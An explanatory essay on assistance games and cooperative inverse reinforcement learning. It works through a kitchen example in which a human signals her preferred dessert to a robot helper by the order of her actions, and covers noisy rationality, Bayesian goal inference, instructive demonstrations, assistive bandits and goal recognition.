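# Signalling a Preference Through the Order of One's Actions in a Shared Task

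## The cake example and the ideas needed to analyse it

People who work on a task together learn a lot about each other's aims from what each does first. A cook who starts by taking chocolate from the cupboard strongly suggests that she is making a chocolate dessert, while one who starts with flour could be making almost anything. A cook with a helper may therefore choose a slower order of steps, partly to show the helper her aim early. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much slower it is and what the helper infers from it.

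### The kitchen

A human wants either a chocolate cake or an apple pie. Both need flour, and the cake also needs chocolate while the pie needs apples. She fetches the two ingredients for her dessert herself, in either order. A robot sees her first move and then should fetch the matching vessel, either a cake tin or a pie dish. The robot does not know which dessert she wants, and she cannot tell it in words.

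The finished dessert is worth 10. Her fetching costs 1 if she takes the flour first and 2 if she takes the filling first, so flour first is the quicker order. The wrong vessel loses 4, since somebody has to put it back and bring the other one, and picking up the wrong filling also loses 4. The robot need not commit itself after her first move. For a cost of 1.5 it can wait for her second, and by then the dessert is plain. If she wants cake, the pair's total payoffs are these:

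| Human's first move | Robot fetches the tin | Robot waits | Robot fetches the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 9 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Chocolate | 8 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Apples (a mistake) | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |

If she wants pie, the same numbers hold with chocolate and apples swapped, and the tin and the dish swapped.

The example rules out division of labour, a common reason for doing things in an odd order. If the robot could fetch flour, the human might go for the chocolate simply because she could leave the flour to the robot. Here she fetches both ingredients and the robot fetches one vessel, whatever the order, and the right vessel depends only on the dessert. If the robot already knew that she wanted cake, it would bring the tin either way, and the pair would get 9 with flour first and 8 with chocolate first. Fetching the chocolate first is an individually suboptimal action, meaning one that would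 be worse than another if she were working alone. It is still worse by 1 beside a robot that knows the dessert, so any gain from it has to come from the information it gives the robot.

### States, actions and a shared reward

The standard model of a single agent making a series of choices is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) lists its components as states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state describes the world at one moment, which in the kitchen means what is on the counter. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and the transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the discount factor, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions in every state. The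 value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and continuing from there.

That model allows only one decision-maker. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) added a second and defined what researchers now usually call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. The original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from somebody's behaviour. Later papers mostly use the two names interchangeably, although Hadfield-Menell described the 2016 game on the podcast AXRP as the simplest member of a wider family.

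The formal definition has eight parts, and each has a counterpart in the kitchen.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world | What is on the counter |
| A_H | The human's actions | Fetch flour, chocolate or apples |
| A_R | The robot's actions | Fetch the tin, fetch the dish, or wait |
| T(s′ \| s, a_H, a_R) | Chance of each next state, given the present one and both actions | No chance involved: whatever they fetch ends up on the counter |
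| Θ | Possible reward parameters; only the human observes the true one, θ | Cake or pie |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward that both receive | The payoffs above |
| P₀(s, θ) | Starting probabilities, which both players know | An empty counter; cake and pie equally likely unless stated otherwise |
| γ | Discount factor | 1, since the task is so short |

In the 2016 definition, the two players choose their actions at the same time in each round. The kitchen example follows the turn-taking version used in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), where the human moves first and the robot sees her move before choosing its own.

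A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the natural measure of a pair is the reward it can expect on average over the goals the human might have. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write this joint expected return as

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ) ],

where E stands for the average over starting states, goals and any randomness in the play. The human's policy may depend on θ. The robot's may depend only on what it has seen.

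For a single exchange, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the human's policy as a map from what she privately knows to an action, and the assistant's as a map from her action to its own. In the kitchen, the human's policy gives a first move for each of two desserts, and the robot's gives a response to each of three first moves. Excluding policies that randomise, she has 9 to choose from and the robot has 27, which makes 243 pairs, few enough to check by hand. Most earlier work was at about this scale, with at most ten or so possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, with an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰.

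Because the reward is shared, the human and the robot share the loss of 4 points when the vessel is wrong. This gives her a reason to make her wishes clear and the robot a reason to pay attention, even though the payoffs include no separate reward for teaching or learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as a key property of the game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, recommends checking that any such model reduces to the ordinary single-agent problem when only one player is left. The kitchen example passes this check, since without the robot the human has no reason to signal her wishes and flour first is the best order.

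### The noisily rational human

If the human always took the best action for herself alone, she would always fetch flour first. Real people are less regular, and a robot that assumed perfect regularity would have no idea what to make of an exception. The usual remedy is to model the human as noisily rational: she chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. In symbols,

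π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions open to her. The literature also calls this the softmax or Boltzmann rule. The number β, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly value governs choice. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she settles on the best action.

Suppose a human wants cake and acts as if she were alone. Taking flour first is worth 9 to her, chocolate first 8, and apples first 4. (These values leave out fetching the vessel, which she would also have to do alone, because it lowers all three equally and drops out of the formula.) With β = 1 she takes flour first about 73 per cent of the time, chocolate about 27 per cent, and apples about half of one per cent. With β = 3 the share of flour rises to 95 per cent and that of apples falls almost to zero. She therefore sometimes takes an action slightly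 worse than the best, but rarely a much worse one, even when β is modest.

If there are at least three actions, the exponential rule is the only one under which better actions are always likelier and the ratio between the probabilities of any two actions depends only on the difference in their values. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, traces the argument for this to R. Duncan Luce's work of 1959. Luce wanted to model how people choose, whereas Pitis treats the conditions as a standard for designed agents. The kitchen example uses the rule as Luce did. So does most work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training of AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the rule as the standard model of the person giving those judgments, usually with a single fixed β.

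A known weakness of the rule is that it counts near-identical actions separately. If "fetch flour" is split into "fetch flour with the left hand" and "fetch flour with the right hand", the combined share of flour at β = 1 rises from 73 to 84 per cent, although the options are substantively the same. Pitis therefore limits the case for the rule to genuinely distinct actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid the problem in their example by counting equivalent actions as one, and the three first moves in the kitchen example are counted the same way.

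### What the robot believes

Before the human moves, the robot has a prior belief, written b, which gives a probability to each dessert. After her move it has a posterior belief, b⁺. Bayes' rule connects them. For a first move a,

b⁺(cake | a) = b(cake) π_H(a | cake) / [ b(cake) π_H(a | cake) + b(pie) π_H(a | pie) ].

The robot weighs each dessert by how likely it was beforehand and by how likely the human was to make this move if she wanted that dessert. This rule requires the human's policy π_H, which the robot must assume because it observes only one move.

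An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how much the assumption matters. A human makes two items of office stationery, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot that has watched her then makes a large batch. Her preference is a number θ between 0 and 1, where higher values favour paperclips, and the robot initially treats all values as equally likely. Suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below one third. A robot that knows this and sees two staples can rule out everything above one third, and it does best to act as though θ were 1/6, the midpoint of the remaining range. Now suppose she makes two staples whenever θ is below one half, which is what she would do if she cared only about the two items in front of her. A robot that knows this and sees the same two staples should act as though θ were 1/4, because her policy is different.

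### Informing the robot and changing the counter

Fetching the chocolate first informs the robot and also puts the chocolate on the counter, where it is needed for the cake. Many formal models keep these two effects apart. For example, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides each agent's actions into two non-overlapping sets. Environment actions affect the world and the rewards. Communication actions are symbols sent over a separate channel. Their only effect is that the other agent sees them, and in the experiments sending them does not reduce the rewards.

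A communicative action, such as answering a question, gives information without changing the state of the task. A physical action changes that state, and may give information as well. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave an example of each on the podcast TalkRL in 2022. In the first, a robot makes a pie crust, waits for its owner Alice to come home, and asks her which filling she wants. Her answer is a communicative action. In the second, a robot notices somebody collecting the ingredients for a pie and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. Collecting the ingredients is a physical action, as is fetching the chocolate first. Such actions cause problems for methods that learn the reward in one step and act on it in another.

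Physical actions can still carry deliberate messages. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Wu, Chen and Gündüz, 2025) studies agents that embed messages in the actions that earn their reward. The more they communicate, the more reward they may have to give up. A small game in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021) illustrates this trade-off. A sender receives one of two equally likely messages and picks one of three actions, worth 4, 3 and 0. A receiver sees the action, guesses the message, and earns ζ for a correct guess. If the sender always takes the action worth 4, the receiver can only guess blindly, and the pair's expected total is 4 + ζ/2. If she takes the action worth 4 for one message and the action worth 3 for the other, their expected total is 3.5 + ζ, which is higher whenever ζ is above 1.

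In that game, an action costs the sender the same whichever message she holds, just as a spoken word would. In the kitchen, the cost can depend on which dessert the human wants. Going for the chocolate first costs 2 if she wants cake and 6 if she wants pie, because for pie she has also picked up the wrong filling. Going for the flour first costs 1 either way.

Two questions about the kitchen remain. When should the human fetch the chocolate first, given that it costs her 1 more than the flour? And what should the robot conclude from either order? The two questions have to be answered together. The human gains nothing from the extra cost unless the robot responds differently to chocolate than to flour, and how the robot should respond depends on when a human like her would fetch the chocolate first.

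## When an inefficient first move is worth its cost

If the human in the kitchen knows how the robot would respond to each first move, she can work out what each move would earn the pair. When she wants cake, she should fetch the chocolate first if

C(chocolate) − C(flour) < E[ℓ | flour] − E[ℓ | chocolate].

Here C is the cost of her fetching, ℓ is what the pair loses if the robot waits or brings the wrong vessel, and E averages over the robot's possible responses to that move. The left side is the extra cost of the detour, which is 1. The right side is how much the detour reduces the average loss by improving the robot's response.

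Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a general version, in which the human values a move by averaging the pair's whole payoff over the robot's likely responses. A move can then be valuable because it advances the task, leads to a better response, or both. In research on how people coordinate their movements, Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013) similarly describe people as deciding whether and how much to signal by weighing what they lose by changing their behaviour against what the joint action gains. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* describes the same trade-off as central to assistance games.

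### When both desserts are equally likely

Suppose the robot thinks cake and pie are equally likely, and learns nothing from the flour coming first. If it guesses after seeing the flour, the pair gets 9 half the time and 5 half the time, an average of 7. If it waits, they get 7.5 for certain, so it waits.

If the human fetches the chocolate first, the robot can be nearly sure that she wants cake, because someone making a pie would lose a lot by fetching chocolate. The robot brings the tin, and the pair gets 8. She gives up an extra 1 to avoid losing 1.5 by waiting, a net gain of 0.5. The same calculation applies to a human who wants pie and fetches the apples first.

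The gain depends on the robot responding as she expects. If it waited after chocolate as well, the pair would get only 6.5. If it instead brings the tin with probability r after seeing the chocolate, and the dish otherwise, the expected payoff with the desserts equally likely is 8 − 4(1 − r). The signal is worth sending only if this is above 7.5, which requires r to be above 7/8.

### When the robot expects pie

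If the robot instead believes that pie has probability 0.8, then after flour it expects to lose 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 by bringing the dish at once and 1.5 by waiting, so it brings the dish.

A human who wants pie gets 9 by fetching the flour first, the highest payoff in the game. Fetching the apples first would reduce this to 8, so she has no reason to signal. A human who wants cake gets 5 by fetching the flour first and 8 by fetching the chocolate first. Signalling gains her 3, six times what it did when the desserts were equally likely, and it now needs to work only slightly more than one time in four to be worthwhile.

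Averaged over both desserts, the pair does best if the human signals only when she wants cake, with an expected reward of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.8. If she never signals, they can expect 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2. If she fetches the filling first whichever dessert she wants, they get 8, which is worse than never signalling.

The difference between the two humans comes from what the human and the robot each know. The robot has to average over desserts, and bringing the dish is a sensible bet given its belief, but the human knows whether that bet will fail. So a cook whose helper has mostly seen her bake pies has good reason to reach for the chocolate on the day she wants cake, and no reason to reach for the apples on other days.

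### How the answer changes with the costs

The table below gives the payoffs for a human who wants cake when only one of the three costs changes. Where the robot guesses between equally likely desserts, the payoff is an average.

| Change | Equal odds: flour first | Equal odds: chocolate first | Pie at 0.8: flour first | Pie at 0.8: chocolate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
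| Detour costs 2 extra instead of 1 | 7.5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Wrong vessel loses 1.5 instead of 4 | 8.25 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Wrong vessel loses 10 instead of 4 | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Waiting costs 0.5 instead of 1.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Waiting costs 3 instead of 1.5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The detour adds a loss of c, using the wrong vessel adds a loss of L, and waiting adds a loss of w. If the desserts are equally likely, a robot that sees the human get flour first can either wait and lose w or guess and lose L/2 on average. It takes the smaller loss, so the human should signal when c is less than both w and L/2. A larger c, a smaller L or a smaller w can each be enough to make getting flour first the better choice.

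Suppose the robot expects pie but the human wants cake. If 0.2L is less than w, the robot will bring the dish unless she signals, so she should signal if c is below L. If 0.2L is greater than w, the robot prefers to wait, and she should signal only if c is below w.

Raising the loss for a wrong vessel from 4 to 10 makes mistakes worse, but it cuts her gain from signalling from 3 to 0.5 because the robot becomes too cautious to make the mistake. A human who wants pie now has a reason to signal, because the robot's caution lowers her payoff from starting with flour from 9 to 7.5, while starting with apples brings her 8.

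If waiting carries a penalty of only 0.5, the robot waits under either belief. The detour then carries a larger penalty than the delay it would prevent, so the human can start with the flour and show her preference with her second move.

### Signals that cost the pair nothing

In some tasks c is zero, so any signal that improves the robot's response is worth sending. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this zero-cost pedagogy. It requires that, for every goal, the human has a move that identifies the goal and still lets the pair do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

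One example is a building task with four blocks. After the first two are stacked, one possible shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one block and the robot places the last. If she wants the shape with a block on top, she could place either of its missing blocks herself. Placing the top one shows which shape she wants, and she can then use a block at the side to signal the other shape. Neither choice wastes a block. In the kitchen task, the two first moves are not equally efficient, because starting with chocolate gives at most 8, while starting with flour could give 9.

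A move that would be wasteful for a human working alone can leave the pair no worse off. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), analyses a cooking game where this happens. A sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread. A soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In each round, the human and the robot each prepare one portion or do nothing.

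In the best solution, the robot starts with the meat, which both recipes need. The human starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. If she were cooking alone, doing nothing would only delay her meal. But she and the robot can prepare four portions in two rounds, and a sandwich needs only three, so her idle turn causes no delay. In the version with three ingredients, this kind of solution produced the right recipe every time. When the human acted as if she were alone and the robot interpreted her actions that way, the pair failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes.

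### Why an expert may demonstrate inefficiently

The kitchen robot has to respond after one move. In other tasks, a human first demonstrates something and the robot later works alone, so a small loss of efficiency during the demonstration can lead to much larger gains later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in 2016 that efficient behaviour is not always the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects efficient behaviour.

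The proof uses the stationery example again. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. After seeing them, the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. An expert who considers only her own two items makes one of each only when θ is exactly one half.

A robot that expects a solitary expert does best to respond to two staples with 90 staples, to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each. A human who foresees those responses is really choosing between three totals:

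- 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ)
- 51 of each, worth 51
- 92 paperclips, worth 92θ

The mixed total is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554). Over almost all of that range, an expert working alone would have made two of the same item.

When θ = 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. If she makes one item of each kind instead of two staples, she loses 0.02 in immediate value. But the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, which is a gain of 4.1. The robot has no reason to change its responses once it knows that she demonstrates in this way, because two staples now indicate a somewhat stronger preference for staples, and one of each still indicates a preference near one half.

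The theorem shows only that such games exist, and the average benefit in this one is small. If all values of θ are equally likely, the solitary expert and the robot together earn 69 on average, and the better demonstration adds about 0.27. The human acts differently for only about 11 per cent of possible preferences, those where she likes both items almost equally.

### The navigation experiment

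Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested whether the benefit could be larger in a task with more to learn. Their simulated robot moved around a grid where the reward at each place depended on 3 or 10 features, each strongest at one point and weaker further away. The human's preferences were weights on these features, each between −1 and 1. For the first half of the time, the human steered the robot from the middle of the grid. The robot then started from a random place and acted alone on the preferences it had inferred.

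The robot used a standard method called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the human as noisily rational and looks for weights that would explain the features along her route. The experiment compared two ways of choosing that route. The solitary expert collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The instructive demonstrator chose the route τ that maximised

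φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward collected along the route, where φ(τ) counts how much of each feature the route contains and θ gives the true weights. The second term is a penalty that grows as the route's feature count moves away from φ_θ, the count the robot would expect, on average, from somebody with those weights. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to match the robot's expectations, and the researchers chose it by cross-validation before the game began.

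Like the kitchen rule, this weighs reward against information. The penalty is only a proxy for the loss from the robot's later mistakes, which would have taken a lot of computation to work out for every route.

In an example with two rewarding areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where the best place was. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas, which taught the robot much more about the whole map.

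The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights and tested both kinds of demonstration on each. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on the inferred weights instead of the true ones. They also measured how much the inferred and true weights differed in the routes they predicted and the rewards they assigned. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his dissertation, and lower is better on all three measures.

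| Measure | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence between predicted routes | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant (F > 962, p < 0.0001). They removed about 98 per cent of the regret with 3 features and about 73 per cent with 10. With 10 features, the robot's estimate of the rewards was still poor, but it had learned enough to act much better.

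Regret here measures the robot's performance after the demonstration and leaves out the reward that the human gave up while demonstrating, so the table does not show the net gain. Over a long enough period of independent work, the robot's better performance would outweigh any fixed sacrifice. The demonstrator was also an algorithm that knew how the robot would make its inferences, so experiments on people are needed to find out whether they choose informative actions in this way.

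A follow-up varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from any route. If it expected near-perfect behaviour, it predicted the same route for many different preferences, so the human could not show which one they held. The value of an inefficient demonstration therefore also depends on the robot's model of the human.

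### When the human is still learning what she wants

So far the human has known her own preferences. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a human who must learn them from experience. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a person repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown at first. She must divide her time between trying out arms and using the one that seems best.

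In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm in each round and the robot decides which arm to pull. Only the human sees the reward, so the robot has to work out from her suggestions how the earlier pulls went.

One simple strategy for the human is win-stay-lose-shift. If the last arm gave a reward, she suggests it again. If it gave nothing, she suggests one of the others at random. Suppose the arms are four brands of chocolate, A to D, and each bar is either good or bad:

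1. The robot buys brand A. The bar is good, so the human asks for A again.
2. From this the robot knows that the bar was good. It buys B anyway, to learn about a brand it has not tried.
3. The bar from B is bad, so the human asks for one of the other three brands at random, say D.
4. The robot can ignore the choice of D. She did not ask for B again, so the bar from B must have been bad.

This is a poor way for the human to choose chocolate when she acts alone. She abandons her favourite brand after a single bad bar, however much experience she has, and spends a fixed share of her time on worse brands. Her total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas with a good strategy it would grow only with the logarithm of that number.

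The robot's help removes the weakness. The robot learns every reward exactly by comparing the last brand it bought with her next request. It can then follow any strategy it could have used had it seen the rewards itself, including the best one. Chan and colleagues proved that the pair can match the lowest regret possible for a single well-informed learner.

They checked this in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, averaged over 100,000 runs. For each human strategy, they trained a neural network to play the robot. With the robot's help, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. The robot increased the human's total reward by 3.75, which implies that her regret was about 7.25 when she played alone.

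The Gittins index was the best strategy alone, but pairing it with its trained robot raised its regret by 0.71 to about 3.9, so the team with the worse learner did better. This reversal came from imperfect training, since a robot that just followed the Gittins suggestions would have kept the regret at 3.2. Across twelve strategies, the assisted pair's regret tended to be lower when the first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm (r = −0.82), and this wider pattern does not depend on the Gittins reversal.

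The kitchen rule makes it easy to predict that a better learner need not make a better team, which Chan and colleagues call surprising. The robot decides which arm to pull, so the human's suggestions don't directly affect the reward, and she can use all of them to inform the robot. They are communicative actions, unlike fetching the chocolate. The setting is also very simple. Pulling an arm never changes which options come next, and standard learning strategies take the place of real people. The result shows that how well a strategy works alone can be a bad guide to how well it works in a team, but it doesn't show how much real helpers would gain.

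Two variants more closely resemble the kitchen example. In one, the human and the robot take turns pulling arms. In the other, the robot decides each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human pull one. In both, the robot learns about the human's preferences only from the arms she pulls, so an informative choice of a bad arm now loses reward. Win-stay-lose-shift became less attractive under these rules, but it was still easier for the robot to help a human whose strategy was more predictable and informative.

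## What the order reveals if the human is not signalling

A human who signals relies on the robot to respond differently to chocolate than to flour. A robot can do this without expecting signals, by treating her as a literal human, one who acts as if alone, without regard to what the robot will infer. A robot that interprets her actions this way is called a literal robot.

### The literal robot's calculation

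Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many ways of learning rewards from people as versions of one procedure. The learner treats what somebody did as a choice from a set of options, works out how good each option would be under each reward she might have, and assumes that she is noisily rational. With a rationality parameter of 1 and a prior belief of 0.2 in cake, the procedure runs as follows for the first move in the kitchen:

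1. Whichever dessert she wants, a solitary human opens with flour with probability 0.727, with the right filling with probability 0.268, and with the wrong filling with probability 0.005. These are the shares that the exponential rule gave earlier for moves worth 9, 8 and 4.
2. If she takes flour, the robot multiplies both desserts by the same 0.727, and its belief in cake stays at 0.2.
3. If she takes chocolate, the robot multiplies cake by 0.268 and pie by 0.005, a ratio of about 55 to 1. The odds on cake go from 1 to 4 against to nearly 14 to 1 in favour, which is a belief of 0.93.

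The ratio of 55 is exp(4β), where 4 is the loss from picking up the wrong filling. The detour doesn't affect the ratio, because going for the chocolate first adds a loss of 1 whichever dessert she wants. Going for the chocolate first would be equally strong evidence if the detour added a loss of 3.

Seeing a literal human start with flour gives the robot no information about which dessert they are making, because they are equally likely to start with it for either one. Steps that suit many dishes are common in real cooking. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a kitchen with 30 possible recipes, where steps such as chopping vegetables or boiling water fit so many dishes that the robot needs a more distinctive action to infer the right one.

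If the human gets the chocolate first, the robot brings the tin, because it expects to lose 0.27 by doing so and 1.5 by waiting. If the human gets the flour first, the robot brings the dish. These same responses made the signal worth 3 to a human who wants cake when the robot expects pie, so a robot can benefit from a signal without expecting one.

The robot can benefit from the order even when the human is not signalling. A literal human with β = 1 starts with chocolate on about a quarter of her cake days by chance. If the robot uses this, the pair earns 8.11 on average, compared with 7.91 if it always brings the dish. If she instead starts with chocolate on every cake day and flour on every pie day, the pair earns 8.8 with the same robot.

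The strength of the inference depends on how rational the robot assumes she is. At β = 0.25, chocolate raises the robot's belief in cake to only 0.40, so the robot does better to wait. It brings the tin only if β is above about 0.47.

### Partial and complete sequences

The order matters in the kitchen because the robot has to choose a vessel midway. A learner that could wait for the finished dessert would get little from it. To show why, it helps to use a model that assigns probabilities to whole sequences instead of single actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced such a model, the one behind the navigation experiment in the previous section. The probability of a sequence ζ is

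P(ζ | θ) = exp(R(ζ; θ)) / Z(θ),

where R is the total reward of the sequence and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(R) over all possible sequences. Two orders with the same total reward are therefore equally likely.

A model that chooses action by action can give equally good sequences of actions different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places, two of which begin with the same road. Their model gives each route a probability of one third, while the action-by-action model gives one half to the route that begins with a different road and a quarter to each of the other two. An order can therefore look unusual merely because of how the options branch.

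Now suppose that the total reward is the value of the finished dessert minus the cost of making it, and that the cost depends on the order but not on which dessert she wanted:

R(ζ; θ) = V(dessert; θ) − C(ζ).

When the robot compares cake with pie, it divides one probability by the other:

P(ζ | cake) / P(ζ | pie) = exp( V(dessert; cake) − V(dessert; pie) ) × Z(pie) / Z(cake).

Because the cost C(ζ) cancels, any two orders that end in the same dessert lead to the same belief about which dessert she wanted, however wasteful one of them was.

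In the kitchen as described so far, a finished cake settles the question anyway. But the cancellation also holds if she sometimes makes the wrong dessert. Suppose she can leave a wrong filling uncorrected and end up with the other dessert, which is worth 6 to her instead of 10. A human who wants cake then gets 9 or 8 from making a cake, depending on the order, and one who wants pie gets 5 or 4 from making the same cake. Either way the difference is 4, so a finished cake is 55 times likelier from the human who wanted it. From a prior of 0.2, the robot's belief in cake develops like this:

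| What the robot has seen | Flour, then chocolate | Chocolate, then flour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The first ingredient | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Both ingredients | 0.93 | 0.93 |

If the human fetches the chocolate first, the robot learns their preference one step earlier. This is valuable only if the robot has something to do in that step.

Research on goal recognition, which tries to work out where somebody is heading from what they have done, has a closely related theorem. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, consider somebody walking through an airport towards an unknown gate. A standard method scores each gate by the cost of the best route that passes through all the places where observers saw the walker, minus the cost of the best route from the entrance. The cost already paid is the same for every gate, so it drops out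 of any comparison. What remains for each gate is

(best cost from the present position) − (best cost from the entrance).

A walker who criss-crossed the terminal for coffee and a newspaper gets the same ranking of gates as one who went straight to the same spot. The theorem covers only the ranking, so the probabilities can differ.

Masters and Sardina name three conditions for this result: the observer knows the starting point, the present position captures everything relevant about the walker, and the walker covered the stretches in the order observed. They warn that task planning may not meet these conditions, since people can sometimes reverse steps or do them at the same time. In the kitchen, the contents of the counter correspond to the walker's position. When the robot has to act, only one ingredient is there, so the counter shows which came first. Once both are there, it looks the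 same after either order.

The cancellation also assumes that earlier steps take the same effort under every goal and are otherwise unrelated to it, but in real behaviour they are often related. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) tested two planning-based methods on somebody who had been drinking beer and was on the way to the toilet. Both methods recognised the goal only at the fifth of the later actions, shortly before the person got there, and a record of 28 earlier actions made no difference. Going to the toilet does not require drinking beer, so the methods did not count the drinking as evidence for that goal, whereas a learner with experience of people would have used it to guess sooner.

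### Other reasons for starting with the chocolate

A literal robot attributes every unusual order to noise, but an unusual order can have other causes. The chocolate may be nearer than the robot thinks. The cook may be following a habit, be mistaken about where the flour is, or like to start with the chocolate. How much any of these misleads the robot about the dessert depends on whether it would also lead her to go to the chocolate first when she wants pie.

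Suppose the chocolate is next to the flour, so that taking it first requires no extra effort. A human who wants cake then starts with each ingredient about half the time. Taking the chocolate first raises the robot's belief that the human wants cake from 0.2 to 0.90, slightly less than before. Taking the flour first now lowers that belief to 0.15, because many people who want cake would have started with the chocolate. A robot with an outdated map of the cupboards would reach nearly the right belief in both cases.

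If the chocolate is in its old place but she gets enjoyment worth 1 from starting with it, all the probabilities are the same. However long the robot watches her bake in an unchanged kitchen, it cannot learn whether convenience or enjoyment explains the order.

Habit can be more harmful. Suppose that on one day in ten she goes to the chocolate cupboard first out of routine, whatever she is baking. She then goes there first with probability 0.34 on cake days and 0.10 on pie days. Seeing her do so raises the robot's belief in cake only to 0.45, so the robot should wait. A habit specific to one dessert has the opposite effect. If her routine starts with chocolate for cakes but not for pies, going to the chocolate first is even stronger evidence of cake than it is from a literal human.

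A mistaken belief can weaken the evidence in the same way, for instance if she sometimes opens the chocolate cupboard expecting flour. This is why Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe interpreting actions as inferring beliefs as well as goals and desires.

People tend to underrate habit when they interpret others. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the shortest route home from work, twice for some participants and eight times for others. When a shorter route then opened, 94 per cent of those who had seen two trips expected the commuter to take it, as did 86 per cent of those who had seen eight.

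When the researchers revealed that the commuter had kept to the old route, 43 per cent of the first group and 57 per cent of the second attributed this to habit or routine. The participants could therefore think of habit as an explanation, but they mostly did not use it to make their predictions. Gershman and colleagues compare this with earlier work on virtual mazes, in which most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts after nine repetitions.

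Another reason to do a task first is to get it off one's mind. Psychologists call the tendency to start or finish tasks early, even when this takes extra effort, pre-crastination. In *Which task will we choose first?*, Fournier, Coder and colleagues (2019) asked people to fetch two buckets, one near and one further along the same path, and bring both back. It is easier to walk past the near bucket and pick it up on the way back. According to Washington State University's *Precrastination*, 80 per cent of the participants instead picked up the near bucket first, carried it to the far one, and then carried both back.

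Angleton, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Pre-crastination and path planning* and favour the explanation that picking an object up early leaves one less thing to remember. People picked objects up early more often when they also had to remember a list. Simple attraction to the nearest object seems a less likely explanation, because people in the original bucket experiments still preferred the near bucket after waiting up to four seconds. *To PREcrastinate or not to PREcrastinate*, from the Psychonomic Society, reports that the tendency weakened when carrying the object took concentration, as with a cup of water.

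These participants had no helper to inform, yet most chose the order that took more physical effort. A noisily rational model that includes only the effort of carrying would predict that fewer people choose that order than the other. The usual fix is to add what the model left out, in this case the effort of remembering, and the order they chose may then be the best one.

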